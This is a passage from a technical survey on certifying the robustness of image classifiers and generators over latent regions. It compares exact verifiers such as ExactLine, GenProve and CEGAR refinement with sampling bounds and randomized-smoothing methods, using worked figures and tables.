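| Latent dimensions | Most pieces from one layer of 100 neurons |
|---|---|
| 1 | 101 |
| 2 | 5,051 |
| 4 | about 4.1 million |
| 8 | about 203 billion |

Trained networks probably stay well below these limits, as they do on a line. But extra dimensions also increase the work for methods that don't track pieces. Making every box 100 times narrower means splitting a line into 100 parts, but an eight-dimensional set into 100⁸, or 10¹⁶.

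Polytopes are also harder to store. A segment has two endpoints, while a box has 256 corners in eight dimensions and about 4.3 billion in 32, so listing points as ExactLine does becomes impractical. Some verifiers instead use star sets, which describe a polytope by a centre, a few direction vectors and linear constraints on how far one may move along each. Kaulen and colleagues list two such tools, nnenum and NNV, in the 2025 competition, and nnenum competed on the benchmark that includes the road-scene generator. Checking exactly whether a neuron can change sign on a star set requires solving a linear program, whereas ExactLine needs one division for a segment.

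Guaranteed bounds on the share of a latent set that satisfies a property also become harder to compute. GenProve finds a piece's weight from its length, but in a wider region the weight is a volume, and computing the exact volume of a polytope is #P-hard in general. If the region has few dimensions, one could still divide it into equal cells and count those that provably satisfy the property.

### Refining the bounds on a sigmoid

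Many decoders also end in a sigmoid, which has no linear pieces to count. GCERT replaces it with clipping, which changes the decoder. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, by Wu, Tagomori, Robey and colleagues, keeps the sigmoid. Robey includes the method in his thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*.

Their verifier first bounds each sigmoid between two straight lines, as CROWN and DeepPoly do. It then passes the resulting problem to Marabou, a solver that treats ReLUs exactly by splitting them into cases. If Marabou finds no counterexample, the property holds, because the real sigmoid always lies between the two lines.

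If Marabou finds a counterexample, it returns a value for every neuron. The verifier then recomputes each sigmoid from its input. If all the outputs match Marabou's, the counterexample is real and the property is false. If any differ, the counterexample is spurious, and the verifier tightens the bounds at those sigmoids and runs Marabou again. This kind of loop is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR).

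Take the earlier example of a pixel whose sigmoid receives inputs from 0 to 4. The lower line joins the two ends of the curve. Suppose Marabou's counterexample gives this pixel an input of 2 and a value of 0.74, which is on that line but below the true value of 0.88. The verifier replaces the line with two shorter ones that meet on the curve:

from (0, 0.5) to (2, 0.88), and from (2, 0.88) to (4, 0.98).

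The point (2, 0.74) is now outside the bounds. The largest gap between the curve and its lower bound also shrinks from about 0.14 to 0.04. Wu and colleagues prove that two segments are always enough to exclude a spurious point for any S-shaped function, including tanh. Sometimes a single tangent is enough.

A bent bound forces the solver to consider two cases, just as a ReLU does. A generator of handwritten digits has 784 output sigmoids, and one for small colour photographs has 3,072, so bending all the bounds at the start would add a huge number of combinations. Wu and colleagues tried using detailed bounds from the beginning and found this much slower, so they add at most 30 new bounds in the first round and double that limit in each later round.

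The method is sound. Each round removes the counterexample that prompted it, but another may appear, and the paper does not prove that the process ends.

### How large a region can the method certify?

These experiments use the kind of learned perturbation set that Wong and Kolter introduced. The latent region is a ball of radius δ in the latent space of a conditional variational autoencoder. For each pair of a generator and a classifier, Wu and colleagues took 100 correctly classified test images and raised δ in steps of 0.02 until the verifier could no longer prove or disprove the property within 20 minutes. The table gives the range of average certified radii across six such pairs for digits and four for colour photographs.

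| Configuration | Sheared digits | Photographs with fog |
|---|---|---|
| Linear bounds only | 0.080–0.104 | 0.120–0.219 |
| Linear bounds, with case splits on ReLUs | 0.106–0.139 | 0.154–0.273 |
| The same, with refinement of the sigmoids | 0.118–0.157 | 0.172–0.287 |

Refinement raised the radius for every pair of networks, but only by 5% to 13%, which is less than one search step on average. Splitting the ReLUs had already raised it by 25% to 41%. Proofs took an average of one to three minutes with refinement, compared with 8 to 76 seconds without it. The sigmoids were evidently not the main obstacle in these networks. The method helped more on classifiers whose activations were all sigmoids. For one with nine layers, it raised the number of images certified against pixel noise from 57 to 96.

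These radii are also small in absolute terms. They are measured in standard deviations of the generator's latent distribution, so even with a single latent dimension, only about 12% of random draws would fall within 0.157 of the centre. With more dimensions, the share would be much smaller. The certified images therefore show mostly mild shear.

Results also varied with the type of change. At δ = 0.1, the method certified 99 of 100 digits for brightness, 76 for shear and 51 for rotation. At δ = 0.5, it certified 89 for brightness, none for shear and one for rotation. Each type of change has its own generator, so the same δ can produce a barely visible change with one generator and a strong change with another. An image may also be uncertified because the solver ran out of time.

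Training on generated shear helped much more than refining the bounds. Wu and colleagues certified 86.6% of digits at δ = 0.1 after this training, compared with 62.4% after ordinary training and 73.8% after training against pixel noise. Verifiers have also become better at handling smooth functions since 2022. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN can now include general nonlinear functions in its branch-and-bound search, not only ReLUs.

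### Polytopes of right turns and left turns

Parameshwaran and Wang's proofs for driving controllers were quick despite eight latent dimensions, even for a controller based on ResNet-18. This seems to contradict this pessimistic picture, but the way the latent regions were constructed helps to explain the speed.

SEVIN encodes camera images from a driving simulator and labels each latent vector with a steering angle (negative for left, positive for right). It groups the vectors by range of angles. For each group, it samples latent vectors within two standard deviations of the mean and takes their convex hull. It then enlarges the hull slightly in every direction, by 0.05 in the paper's example, to include small variations. The verifier checks one safety property for left turns, one for right turns, and three stricter properties that require the angle to stay within a range.

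The images are simple because preprocessing removes nearly everything except the lane markings. The property concerns only one output number, and the safety version concerns only that number's sign. The two-standard-deviation limit also excludes unusual scenes, where the controller is probably most likely to fail.

Four of the five failures under changed brightness or motion blur concerned the same property, that the steering angle stays between 0.1 and 0.4 on moderate right turns. An angle of 0.42 would violate it without necessarily being dangerous. The failures could also come from the polytope. Because it is a convex hull, it includes the average of any two latent vectors from right turns, which may not decode to a right turn. If it decodes to a straight road, a good controller will steer straight and fail the test. Parameshwaran and Wang argue that the decoder's continuity rules this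 out, but a continuous decoder can easily produce a straight road at some point between two right turns.

The labels matter even more. In one passage, SEVIN takes the steering angle from the simulator's autopilot, but in the formal definition it takes the angle from the controller under test. Under that definition, an image of a right turn would go into the left-turn group if the controller steered left on it. The controller's mistakes would then help define which answers count as correct, so a proof would be much weaker evidence of safe driving.

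### Noise on a transmitted latent vector

The semantic communication system of Le and colleagues gives better evidence of how much dimension matters. A transmitter encodes an image as 16 to 64 numbers and sends them by radio. The receiver decodes them into an image, which a task network classifies. Noise can enter at three places, so the property is

F(D(E(x, s) + n + ε)) = F(x),

where E, D and F are the encoder, decoder and task network. The number s sets how much the original image is blurred, n is an attacker's noise and ε is ordinary radio noise. Both kinds of noise are added to the latent vector, so the verifier has to deal with a box around it that extends in every latent dimension.

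The attacker's noise comes from another neural network with a limit on its power. The framework, VSCAN, first computes the smallest and largest noise this network can produce in each dimension by solving an optimisation problem with a yes-or-no variable for each ReLU. It then passes the combined networks to α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT, another verifier based on case splits. The box defined by these noise bounds includes noise the attacker can't produce, so VSCAN checks each counterexample against the noise network before accepting it.

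VSCAN proved 263 of the 600 properties, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 291 others. Of the 300 properties for colour photographs, 232 were false, so at most 68 of the proofs concern colour photographs and the rest concern small pictures of clothing. The 600 properties come from only 20 images, each combined with ten ranges of attacker's noise and three power limits.

A further experiment varied the size of the latent vector, with 300 properties for each size. The table gives the results with NeuralSAT.

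| Latent dimensions | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 150 | 105 | 45 |
| 32 | 13 | 95 | 192 |
| 64 | 1 | 94 | 205 |

Le and colleagues conclude that compact latent vectors are more secure. The table doesn't support this, because the number of counterexamples also falls slightly as the dimension grows. The number of timeouts increases, so the larger systems may be just as robust even though the verifier can no longer prove it.

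Each latent size needs a separately trained system, so differences between sizes may partly reflect the random seed. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten copies of a digit classifier that differed only in their seed. Their accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points, but the share of images certified against pixel noise averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. VSCAN's fall from 50% to about 4% between 16 and 32 dimensions is about one and a half times that standard deviation, so it would be worth repeating with other seeds. The further fall at 64 dimensions and a similar pattern with α,β-CROWN make chance a less likely explanation.

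The guarantee also doesn't cover transmissions with extreme radio noise. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so VSCAN cuts it off at three standard deviations in each dimension. Noise in a single dimension stays within that limit 99.7% of the time. If the noise is independent across dimensions, it stays within the limit in every dimension about 96% of the time with 16 dimensions, but only about 84% with 64.

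### Training an autoencoder so that its error can be certified

Xu, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Support Is All You Need for Certified VAE Training*, handle this last problem more carefully. They bound how badly a variational autoencoder can reconstruct an image when someone adds pixel noise. The autoencoder draws its latent vector at random, and no finite region contains every possible draw. They therefore choose a box certain to contain at least 95% of draws, which they call a support set, and bound the decoder's error everywhere in that box.

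Suppose interval arithmetic shows that, for every allowed noise pattern, the encoder gives a latent entry a mean between −0.1 and 0.1 and a standard deviation of at most 0.5. The interval from −1 to 1 then contains at least 95% of draws, because even the worst case, a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, puts about 95.02% inside it. With 32 independent entries, the probabilities multiply, so each interval must contain about 99.84% of draws (0.95 to the power of 1/32) to keep the joint probability at 95%.

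If the decoder's error is below some limit everywhere in the box, a random draw has an error below that limit with a probability of at least 95%. The proof uses no random samples, so it resembles GenProve's guaranteed bound on the share of points that satisfy a property. The proof does not limit the error for the other 5% of draws.

The whole calculation is differentiable, so Xu and colleagues can use the bound as a training loss. Their method, CIVET, combines three boxes that cover 65%, 80% and 95% of the draws. The results below are average squared errors per pixel for handwritten digits with pixel noise of up to 0.1.

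| Training | Error without noise | Worst of two attacks | Certified bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0023 | 0.0873 | 0.1426 |
| Against pixel noise | 0.0025 | 0.0102 | 0.0648 |
| CIVET | 0.0027 | 0.0078 | 0.0089 |

CIVET improves the certified bound more than it improves the autoencoder's measured behaviour. Training against pixel noise lowered the error under attack almost as much as CIVET did, but left the bound more than six times as high as the error under the worst attack. With CIVET, the bound is about 14% higher than the error under its worst attack. CIVET makes the networks more robust and easier to analyse, so even simple boxes give useful bounds. However, in the test on small colour photographs with noise of up to 8/255, it raised the error on clean images from 0.0041 to 0.0062 and increased training time from 45 to 296 minutes.

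A low average error doesn't guarantee that an attribute stays the same. An error of 0.0089 over 784 pixels adds up to about 7, so if pixel values run from 0 to 1, seven pixels could change from black to white, which could be enough to turn one digit into another.

For latent segments, the training method may be more useful than the certificate. A decoder trained with boxes might let a verifier cover a line with far fewer parts. But CIVET's boxes surround the encodings of individual training images, so training doesn't directly constrain the decoder halfway between two faces. Adding boxes along lines between random pairs of encodings could cover those points, but it might make the decoder blurrier, since training would penalise rapid changes in the image.

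### Why diffusion models and transformers are harder

The generators in these experiments are small by current standards, and each runs once per image. Most text-to-image systems instead use diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image through a series of denoising steps. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the usual design in *Verify Claimed Text-to-Image Models via Boundary-Aware Prompt Optimization*. A text encoder turns the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the embedding guides each step.

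A diffusion model runs its whole network again at each step, so a verifier has to treat 50 steps as a network 50 times as deep, and errors in the bounds can compound. If each step made the bounds 10% wider than necessary, they would be about 117 times too wide after 50 steps. Until recently, the standard file format for verification problems couldn't express a property that applies the same network several times. Ladner and colleagues report that a new version released in 2026 supports nonlinear operations and several networks, although tools in that year's competition still fell back on the old version for constructs they couldn't handle. Researchers have distilled some diffusion models into generators that need only one or a few steps, and these would be a more realistic place to start.

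Attention causes a different problem, because a transformer's attention layers multiply activations by each other and the network is no longer piecewise linear. Suppose two activations along a line are a and 1 − a, with a from 0 to 1. Their product is never more than 0.25, but interval arithmetic uses only the fact that both lie between 0 and 1, so its upper bound on the product is 1. The layer also applies softmax, which divides exponentials by their sum. Softmax, like a sigmoid in the middle of a network, leaves ExactLine without a formula for its cuts.

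Sound bounds are still possible. Both α,β-CROWN and PyRAT, another verifier in the competition, support transformers, and the 2026 benchmarks included vision transformers. But bounding a classifier's output under faint pixel noise is much easier than bounding a generator's output over a large part of its latent space. Some transformer generators also build an image from discrete tokens, choosing each one based on the ones before it. A tiny change in the input can then change one token and everything that follows, so the images along a line can change abruptly.

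The starting noise is also an input, and for Stable Diffusion v1.4 it has 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 entries. The noise can be fixed while the prompt's embedding moves along a line, but the result then holds only for that noise pattern. To cover 95% of noise patterns with a box like those in CIVET, each entry would have to range over about 4.7 standard deviations in both directions. A typical noise vector has a length of about 128, while the corners of this box are almost 600 from the centre. The verifier would therefore have to prove the property for a huge number of noise vectors that the model would practically never draw. VSCAN could already prove almost nothing at 64 dimensions, far fewer than the 16,384 here.

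Higher resolution also increases the computation needed for verification. A 512 × 512 image has 786,432 colour values, 64 times as many as the CelebA images that GenProve analysed. Diffusion models often work in a smaller latent space to save computation, but then need a separate decoder to produce the full image. Other systems enlarge a small image with a chain of additional networks. The verifier has to analyse the decoder or the enlarging networks as well.

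There seems to be no published proof that a diffusion model keeps an attribute in every image along a line. Several recent papers offer certificates that involve diffusion models, but for other properties. *Denoising growth complexity* (2026) uses samples to certify, with high probability, the accuracy of the sampling procedure. *Cert-LAS* (2026) certifies that an owner can still recognise a text-to-image model after limited changes to its weights. In *Beyond Classification* (2025), the diffusion model only removes noise from images before another network analyses them.

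### From a corgi to a bagel

Zhao and colleagues measured the kind of behavior that a certificate for such a model would have to describe. They interpolated between the embeddings of "a photo of a corgi dog" and "a photo of a bagel" in steps of 0.05, generated ten images at each position with each of five models, and counted the corgis. Each model has its own pattern, which they wanted to use to identify the model behind a commercial service.

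| Model | Where corgis gave way to bagels |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v2.1 | 0.35–0.65 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.45–0.70 |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 0.50–0.65 |
| Openjourney | 0.50–0.80 |
| Dreamlike Photoreal | 0.60–0.75 |

Within these ranges, the same embedding could produce a corgi with one random seed and a bagel with another. The true ranges may well be wider, because even if a model drew a corgi only 90% of the time at some position, there would still be about a 35% chance that all ten images showed corgis.

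A decoder without random noise gives one image and one answer at each position on the line. Here, each position a has a probability p(a) that the image shows a corgi, and the direct counterpart of GenProve's share is the average of p(a) over the line. If p(a) for Stable Diffusion v2.1 falls evenly from 1 to 0 between a = 0.35 and a = 0.65, the average is 0.5. A model that switched abruptly at the midpoint with every seed would have the same average, even though its answer at each position would not depend on the seed.

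A useful certificate would therefore need lower and upper limits on p(a) at every position. It could then show, for example, that at each position in the first third of the line, at least 99% of seeds give a corgi. It would be a stronger claim that at least 99% of seeds give a corgi throughout that third, because different seeds could fail at different positions, and few might pass at all of them.

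The proof would also need a detector to judge what an image shows. Zhao and colleagues use a large vision-language model for this in their main experiments. A verifier would have to analyse that model too, unless a small classifier trained to tell corgis from bagels replaced it.

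## What do sampling and randomized smoothing guarantee instead?

Sampling only requires running the decoder and the detector, so it also works for diffusion models and large transformers, where proofs along a latent segment still seem infeasible. We decode random positions on the segment and count how often the detector finds the attribute. The count gives an interval for the share of the segment where the attribute is detected, with a confidence below 100%. Randomized smoothing also relies on random samples, but it certifies a new classifier, whose output is decided by a vote over many noisy copies of the input.

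### The price of a narrow interval

If k of n random positions pass, the Clopper–Pearson interval contains every share of passing positions that could plausibly have produced this count. At 99.99% confidence, its lower limit is the share at which k or more passes would have a probability of 0.005%, and its upper limit is the share at which k or fewer passes would have that probability.

If all n positions pass, the upper limit is 1 and the lower limit l solves lⁿ = 0.00005. An interval 0.002 wide needs l = 0.998, so

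n = ln(0.00005)/ln(0.998), or about 5,000.

An attribute that passes on half of the line costs far more. For large n, the width is approximately

2 × 3.89 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the observed share and 3.89 is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to 99.99%. With p = 0.5, a width of 0.002 takes about 3.8 million samples, and making the interval ten times narrower takes 100 times as many.

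Mirman and colleagues used this confidence and width to compare sampling with GenProve, and sampling often ran out of time. To estimate how many samples they needed, they drew samples until the interval was narrow enough, then discarded them and drew a fresh set of that size. They needed the fresh set because the stated confidence is guaranteed only if a set's size doesn't depend on its own results. GenProve's limits for "no beard" on the moustache line were 0.00006 apart, and sampling would need about 2.3 billion decoded faces to match that width.

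The confidence also applies to only one interval at a time. Each decoded face gives scores for all 40 attributes, so the same samples can be used for every attribute. However, the chance that at least one of the 40 intervals is wrong can be as high as 0.4%. For 100 pairs of photographs, which give 4,000 intervals, it can reach 40%. Reducing this chance takes few additional samples. If every sample passes, about 9,100 samples per pair are enough to bring the joint chance of an error back down to 0.01%.

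### Can samples show that every position passes?

No number of samples can prove that the whole line passes. If the detector fails on a stretch covering one ten-thousandth of the line, 5,000 random positions will all miss it with probability 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 61%. A million samples would almost certainly hit this stretch, but they would miss one 1,000 times narrower about 90% of the time.

*CC-Cert* (2021) gives the general rule that if all n samples pass, the failing share is at most C/n, where the constant C depends on the confidence level. For a one-sided limit at 99.99% confidence, C is about 9.2, so after a million passes the failing share could still be as high as about nine in a million. Ruling out failures between the samples requires extra information, such as a bound on how fast the score can change.

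A statistical guarantee is enough when we only need to know what share of the line passes. If 180 random positions all pass, we can be 99.99% confident that at least 95% of the line would pass. This sample size works for any decoder and any number of latent dimensions. The method would also work for the line from a corgi to a bagel if we drew a new random seed with each position, but the result would then be an average over seeds as well as positions. Sampling also accounts for the network's actual rounding errors, which a proof in real-number arithmetic leaves out.

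A guarantee that 95% of the line passes offers little protection against an attacker who can search the line and choose a position, because the attacker needs only one failing point.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing can cover every point in a region with a finite number of samples because it replaces the classifier with one whose vote shares can't change suddenly. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, describe the standard procedure, which dates from 2019. Let f be the original classifier. The smoothed classifier g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every entry of the input and returns the class that f gives most often:

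g(x) = the most likely value of f(x + z), with z drawn from N(0, σ²I).

If the winning class has a probability p above 0.5, then g returns the same class for every input within a Euclidean distance of

R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. With p = 0.99, the radius is 2.33σ.

The formula comes from the worst case. Moving the input by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. The winning class loses the most votes when a flat boundary separates its votes from the others and the cloud moves straight towards the other side. Its share then falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than R. For p = 0.99, a move of one σ lowers the share to about 91% at worst.

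In practice nobody knows p exactly, so the program classifies noisy copies of the input, computes a one-sided Clopper–Pearson lower limit for p, and uses that limit in the formula. If the limit is 0.5 or less, the program abstains. The certificate covers every input in the ball, but there is a chance, usually set to 0.1%, that the limit exceeds p and the radius is too large.

The guarantee covers the voting classifier, not f. The original detector may fail at a point inside the ball and be outvoted. Mirman and colleagues likewise distinguish smoothing, a defence with a statistical guarantee, from their verifier, which analyses an existing network without changing it. To benefit from a smoothing certificate, one has to deploy the voting classifier and compute the votes for every input.

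Seferis and colleagues say that 10,000 to 100,000 noisy copies per input are usual, but argue that 100 to 1,000 times fewer are often enough, with little loss. This is plausible when the vote isn't nearly unanimous. If 90% of copies vote for the winning class, 1,000 votes give a radius only about a tenth smaller than 100,000 votes do. The loss is larger for a unanimous vote, because the lower limit depends on the number of votes. At 99.9% confidence, the largest possible radius is 3.81σ with 100,000 votes, 2.46σ with 1,000 and 1.50σ with 100.

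### Smoothing over a known transformation

Smoothing with pixel noise gives a guarantee about changes to pixel values, but it is too weak to cover visible changes. *TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) instead applies a random amount of the transformation to be certified. To certify robustness to brightness changes, for example, it takes a vote over the classifier's predictions on copies of the image with random brightness shifts.

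The method is simplest when applying the transformation twice is the same as applying it once with a different parameter. Brightness shifts have this property, since adding 0.1 and then 0.2 to every pixel equals adding 0.3. An attacker's shift therefore only moves the distribution of random shifts, and the earlier formula applies to one number, the size of the shift, instead of thousands of pixels. With random shifts of standard deviation 0.2 and p = 0.99, the certificate covers every shift up to 0.465 in either direction.

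Knowing the transformation also helps in choosing the noise. Blur can only increase, so Li and colleagues can draw the random amount of blur from an exponential distribution, which has no negative values. At p = 0.99 and equal variance, exponential noise certifies 3.9 standard deviations, compared with 2.3 for Gaussian noise.

Rotation lacks the property because each rotation resamples the pixels, so turning a picture by 15 degrees twice gives a slightly different image from turning it by 30 degrees once. Li and colleagues therefore rotate the picture to many fixed angles and use ordinary pixel noise to certify a ball around each rotated copy. They then bound the largest pixel distance between the picture at any angle and the nearest copy. If this distance is smaller than the smallest certified radius, the certificate covers the whole range of angles.

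Computing the distance bound requires a second, finer grid of angles and a slope bound to cover the gaps between them. The finer grid takes little compute because it only involves comparing images, without any voting. For CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues used 556 angles for voting and 200 finer steps between each neighbouring pair.

The evaluation used 500 images per dataset at 99.9% confidence. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier both gets right and certifies.

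| Change | Dataset | TSS | DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation up to 10° | CIFAR-10 | 70.6% | 62.5% |
| Rotation up to 30° | CIFAR-10 | 63.6% | 10.6% |
| Scaling up to 30% | Handwritten digits | 97.2% | 85.0% |
| Scaling up to 30% | CIFAR-10 | 58.8% | 0% |
| Rotation up to 30° | ImageNet | 30.4% | – |

The two columns describe different guarantees. DeepG's bounds lead to a proof about an ordinary network, with no sampling error in the final result, while TSS certifies a voting classifier that Li and colleagues trained for this purpose. Voting can also reduce accuracy. Under random rotations on ImageNet, the TSS classifier was right on 37.8% of images, compared with 40.0% for an undefended classifier.

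TSS requires a transformation defined in advance as a function of the image and a parameter, so it can't be applied directly to ageing or a turning head. A decoder could supply the function, which would encode the photograph, move its latent vector by α along some direction and decode the result. Applying the function with α and then with β would be the same as applying it once with α + β if encoding a decoded image always returned the latent vector it came from. Hanspal and Lomuscio's shortcut around the decoder depends on the same condition, which real autoencoders meet only approximately.

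### Learning the noise from similar photographs

*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* estimates from data how images like the given one tend to vary, then adds noise that varies in the same way. It does not need a formula or a decoder.

For each photograph x, the method finds the 500 training images with the smallest pixel distance to it. It computes their covariance matrix, which describes how their colour values vary together. The eigenvectors of this matrix are the principal directions u₁, u₂ and so on, and the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along them. The method draws independent Gaussian numbers ε_j with standard deviation σ and adds the noise

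δ = Σ √λ_j ε_j u_j.

The noise is therefore large in directions where the neighbours differ a lot, and close to zero where they agree.

To obtain a certificate, the method divides the coordinate along each direction u_j by √λ_j, which turns the shaped noise back into ordinary Gaussian noise. The standard formula then gives a radius r = σΦ⁻¹(p) in the rescaled coordinates. Scaling back turns the ball of radius r into an ellipsoid around x, with a half-length of r√λ_j along u_j. If r is 0.7 and the neighbours have a standard deviation of 3 in one direction and 0.1 in another, the certificate extends 2.1 in the first and 0.07 in the second.

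The main test used a ResNet-18 that detects smiles in CelebA photographs. For each of 100 images, the test used 30 votes to choose the class and another 100 votes to certify it. At a noise level of σ = 0.5, manifold smoothing had a certified accuracy of 92%, while ordinary smoothing had 45%. At σ = 0.02 the two were nearly equal, at 92% and 93%.

With so much noise, ordinary smoothing classified nearly every face as "not smiling" and certified that answer. Its 45% certified accuracy therefore mostly reflects how many of the 100 people weren't smiling, rather than how well the method worked.

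### Is 92% against 45% a fair comparison?

The same σ gives the two methods very different amounts of noise. At σ = 0.5, the noise vector has a typical length of 194 for ordinary smoothing and only 30 for manifold smoothing. An appendix to the paper separates the effect of this difference from the effects of direction and shape, again on 100 images:

| Noise | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 45% |
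| Ordinary, reduced to the length of the manifold noise | 80% | 47% |
| Same length, spread evenly over the neighbours' directions | 89% | 82% |
| Manifold smoothing | 91% | 86% |

At σ = 0.5, 35 of the 46 percentage points between the first and last rows come from using less noise. Restricting the noise to the neighbours' directions adds nine points, and scaling it by their variances adds two, or two photographs. At σ = 1, using less noise hardly helps, and the choice of directions accounts for 35 of the 41 points. The method therefore has a real advantage, but at σ = 0.5 the advantage is closer to 11 points than to 47.

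The certified regions also differ when the noise is equal. At σ = 0.5, the ball from ordinary smoothing has a radius of 0.75, while the ellipsoid has a typical half-length of about 1.8, judging by the reported average radius and noise length. But 500 neighbours can vary in at most 499 independent directions, and these images have 150,528 colour values. The ellipsoid has no thickness in the remaining directions, so neither region contains the other, and even very faint pixel noise would usually move a photograph out of the ellipsoid.

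With only 100 votes, no rescaled radius can exceed 1.5 times the noise level. Ordinary smoothing reached this limit at σ = 0.5 because it gave the same answer on nearly every copy. Certified accuracy also counts certificates with very small radii, so it is best read together with the average radius, which for manifold smoothing was 0.68 at σ = 0.5 and 1.16 at σ = 1.

A more serious problem is that the noise depends on the photograph. The certificate keeps the noise for x fixed while the input moves to another point z in the ellipsoid. If someone submits z as a new photograph, the method looks up the neighbours of z and uses different noise. The certificate doesn't cover the resulting vote. Ordinary smoothing avoids this by using the same noise everywhere. The paper cites earlier work showing that noise that varies with the input can break soundness unless it varies slowly, but the paper's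 own theorems concern how well the neighbours represent the local shape of the data.

The noise may also change the attribute being tested. The changes the paper describes include altered smiles and open or closed mouths. If a smile disappears somewhere in the ellipsoid, a correct detector should change its answer there, so a certificate that the answer stays the same would certify an error.

Finally, each noisy copy is the photograph plus a weighted mixture of differences between other photographs. This blends pixels, like the double exposures that cause problems for convex verifiers. It probably works better on CelebA than on other datasets because the faces are centred and aligned. The paper says that pixel distance suits such normalised data better than raw natural images. The noise is also unlikely to add convincing glasses if none of the neighbouring photographs shows them.

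### Certificates in a generator's latent space

Zhang and colleagues apply smoothing to a generator's inputs in their comparison of concept bottleneck models with standard classifiers. Their classifier adds Gaussian noise to many copies of a latent vector, decodes each copy, and returns the most common class among the resulting images. The certificate covers a ball of latent vectors, so the decoder can be any size.

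The comparison used 1,000 votes per input and 95% confidence, on generated images for which the two classifiers initially agreed. Generated birds have no true label, so an answer counted as correct if it matched that shared initial answer. On the 200 bird species, the standard classifier generally had the higher smoothed accuracy and the larger certified radius, especially with more noise. On RIVAL-10, both classifiers were correct on every image and had almost the same radii, so that test can't distinguish them. The average radii exclude images on which the classifier abstained or was wrong, so a classifier could raise its average by abstaining on hard images.

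A second certificate covers changes to the generator's concepts, such as the colour of a wing. The generator produces images in which each concept is flipped with probability ρ, and the classifier's result is a vote over those images. The certificate gives the number of concepts an attacker can flip without changing that result.

Suppose there are two classes, ρ is 0.1, and the attacker flips one concept. Before the attack, this concept keeps its original state in 90% of the copies. After the attack, it has that state in only 10%. If a class won 95% of the votes before the attack, in the worst case it won every vote from the 90% of copies with the original state and half the votes from the other 10%. After the attack it would have 10% plus half of 90%, or 55%, and still win. To be guaranteed to win after the attack, a class needs at least about 94.4% of the original votes. With ρ = 0.3, it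 needs only 78.6%.

With more random flipping, the same vote share therefore certifies more flips, although the vote share itself usually falls. Zhang and colleagues found that a higher ρ could reduce accuracy while increasing the certified number of flips. The bottleneck again brought no consistent benefit. On birds, it certified about as many flips as the standard classifier, or fewer.

Latent smoothing could also certify a whole latent segment by covering it with overlapping balls and checking that the same class wins in each, although Zhang and colleagues don't try this. With their settings, a unanimous vote gives a radius of about 2.4σ, or 0.71 at their highest noise level of 0.3. StyleGAN's latent vectors usually have 512 entries, so two random ones are about 32 apart, and covering the line between them would take 23 such balls and only 23,000 decoded images. But the vote may be close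 near the middle of the line, which would make the balls there much smaller. The result would also hold only for the voting classifier.

### Voting over generated views

In *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification*, Brignac, Tian and colleagues (2026) classify radar images of ten kinds of military vehicle. A diffusion-based model takes one image and generates views of the vehicle from randomly chosen angles. A classifier then labels each view, and the labels count as votes for the final classification.

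On 500 images, a standard gradient attack lowered the undefended classifier's accuracy from 90% to 0%. Voting over ten generated views gave 94.2% accuracy under the same attack and 94.7% without it. Ordinary smoothing with faint noise scored 0% under this attack. Another attack, which imitates three extra radar reflections on the vehicle, lowered the undefended classifier's accuracy to 30.5%, while voting over ten views kept accuracy at 85.6%.

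These robustness figures are empirical, and the method offers no certificate. The proof for ordinary smoothing works because moving the input by d moves the noisy copies by exactly d. Here the altered image passes through the view generator, and nobody has bounded how much the generated views can change in response. Brignac and colleagues also leave to future work adaptive attacks, which take the whole defence into account. An attacker who searched for changes that mislead the generator could succeed much more often than these results suggest.

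### What each guarantee covers

The costs in this table come from different hardware and networks, so they indicate only rough orders of magnitude.

| Method | What it certifies | Over which set | Confidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExactLine | The original networks | Every point on a latent segment | Certain, apart from rounding | Memory grows with the number of linear pieces |
| GenProve | Limits on the share that passes, for the original networks | A latent segment | Certain, apart from rounding | Under 30 seconds per pair of CelebA photographs |
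| Clopper–Pearson sampling | Limits on the share that passes, for the original networks | Any set we can sample from | Chosen by the user, such as 99.99% | About 5,000 to 3.8 million samples for a width of 0.002 |
| Randomized smoothing | A voting classifier | Every image in a ball | Usually 99.9% | 10,000 to 100,000 votes per image |
| TSS | A voting classifier | Every image in a range of a known transformation | 99.9% | About 200 to 2,000 seconds per ImageNet photograph |
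| Manifold smoothing | A voting classifier with its noise fixed at the original image | Every image in a flat ellipsoid | 99.9% | 130 votes; about 26 seconds per CelebA photograph, or over 200 when the neighbour search is slow |
| Latent smoothing | A voting classifier that includes the generator | Every latent vector in a ball | 95% | 1,000 decoded images per latent vector |
| Concept smoothing | A voting classifier that includes the generator | Every change of up to a certain number of concepts | 95% | 1,000 decoded images per input |
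| Voting over generated views | Nothing | Only the attacks tested | None | Ten generated views per image |
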